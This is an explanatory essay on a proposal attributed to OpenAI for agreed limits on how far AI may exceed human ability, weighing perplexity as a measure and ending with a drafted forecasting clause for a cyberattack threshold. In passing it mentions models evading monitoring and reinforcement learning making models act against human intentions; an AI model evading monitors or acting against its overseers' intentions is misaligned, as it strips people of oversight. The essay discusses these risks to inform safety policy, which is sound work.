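In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their proposal would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argue for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pause.

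Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a speed limit that rises after engineers improve a road is still a limit, provided that drivers don't decide when it rises. But without a named judge, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were sufficient at the moment when it most wanted to proceed.

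OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, roughly, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

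Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure the week before. It is useful for a system of checkpoints because it is a single number and can still track progress when models approach full marks on a benchmark. Kaplan, of Anthropic, adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Comparing companies is harder, because different ways of dividing text into tokens give different scores, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 300. One divides the text into 250 tokens, for a loss of 1.2 per token and a perplexity of 3.3. The other uses 200 tokens, for a loss of 1.5 per token and a perplexity of 4.5. Dividing by characters instead gives both a loss of 0.3 per character. Companies would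 also have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

Kaplan's reply of 4 December raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

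A company could also avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays as capable. Limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Kaplan also says there is evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica reports, and then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

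Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about but harder to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic.

Loss seems better suited to forecasts and early triggers than to limits. A company could forecast its next model's loss every quarter, publish the result, and reopen its capability forecasts if the loss fell much faster than expected. It would have less reason to distort a number that only triggers a review. The limit could depend instead on tests of the finished model, including its skill at evading monitors, and an outside body could decide when the limit may rise.

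### A clause for one threshold

The clause below combines the protections for a single cyberattack threshold. It is written for a safeguard that takes nine months to build and a forecast that the company revises every three months, so the first stage uses a forecast of the next 12 months. The second stage only requires the company to hold models back, which it can do even if nobody has built the safeguard. The 10% lines and the deadlines are judgements, and a company that expects more harm from being late should choose lower percentages.

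1. The company forecasts when any model it has trained, released or not, will first solve half of a sealed set of hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.
2. On the first day of February, May, August and November, it publishes the chance of this happening within three, 12 and 24 months, and what each figure will be next time if nothing changes.
3. Four outside forecasters with access to the same test results publish their own figures. The median of the five forecasts decides the duties below.
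4. All five forecast again within 14 days if a model solves 35% of the challenges or scores outside the range that the company last predicted.
5. First stage: if the chance within 12 months is at least 10%, the company starts building the safeguard within 14 days.
6. Second stage: if the chance within three months is at least 10%, or a model has already crossed the threshold, the company neither releases a more capable model nor gives staff general access to one until an outside tester confirms that the safeguard works. This applies even if the first stage never began.
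7. A higher forecast takes effect at once. A lower one ends a duty only when an outside reviewer agrees, and the reviewer must answer within 90 days.
8. With each forecast, the company states how much of the change came from passing time, new evidence, corrected measurements, new assumptions and new definitions. If a definition has changed, it also gives the figure under the old one.
9. Every February, the reviewer publishes Brier scores for all forecasts that have reached their dates, next to the score of a simple trend line.
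10. The company gives 12 months' public notice before weakening any part of this clause.
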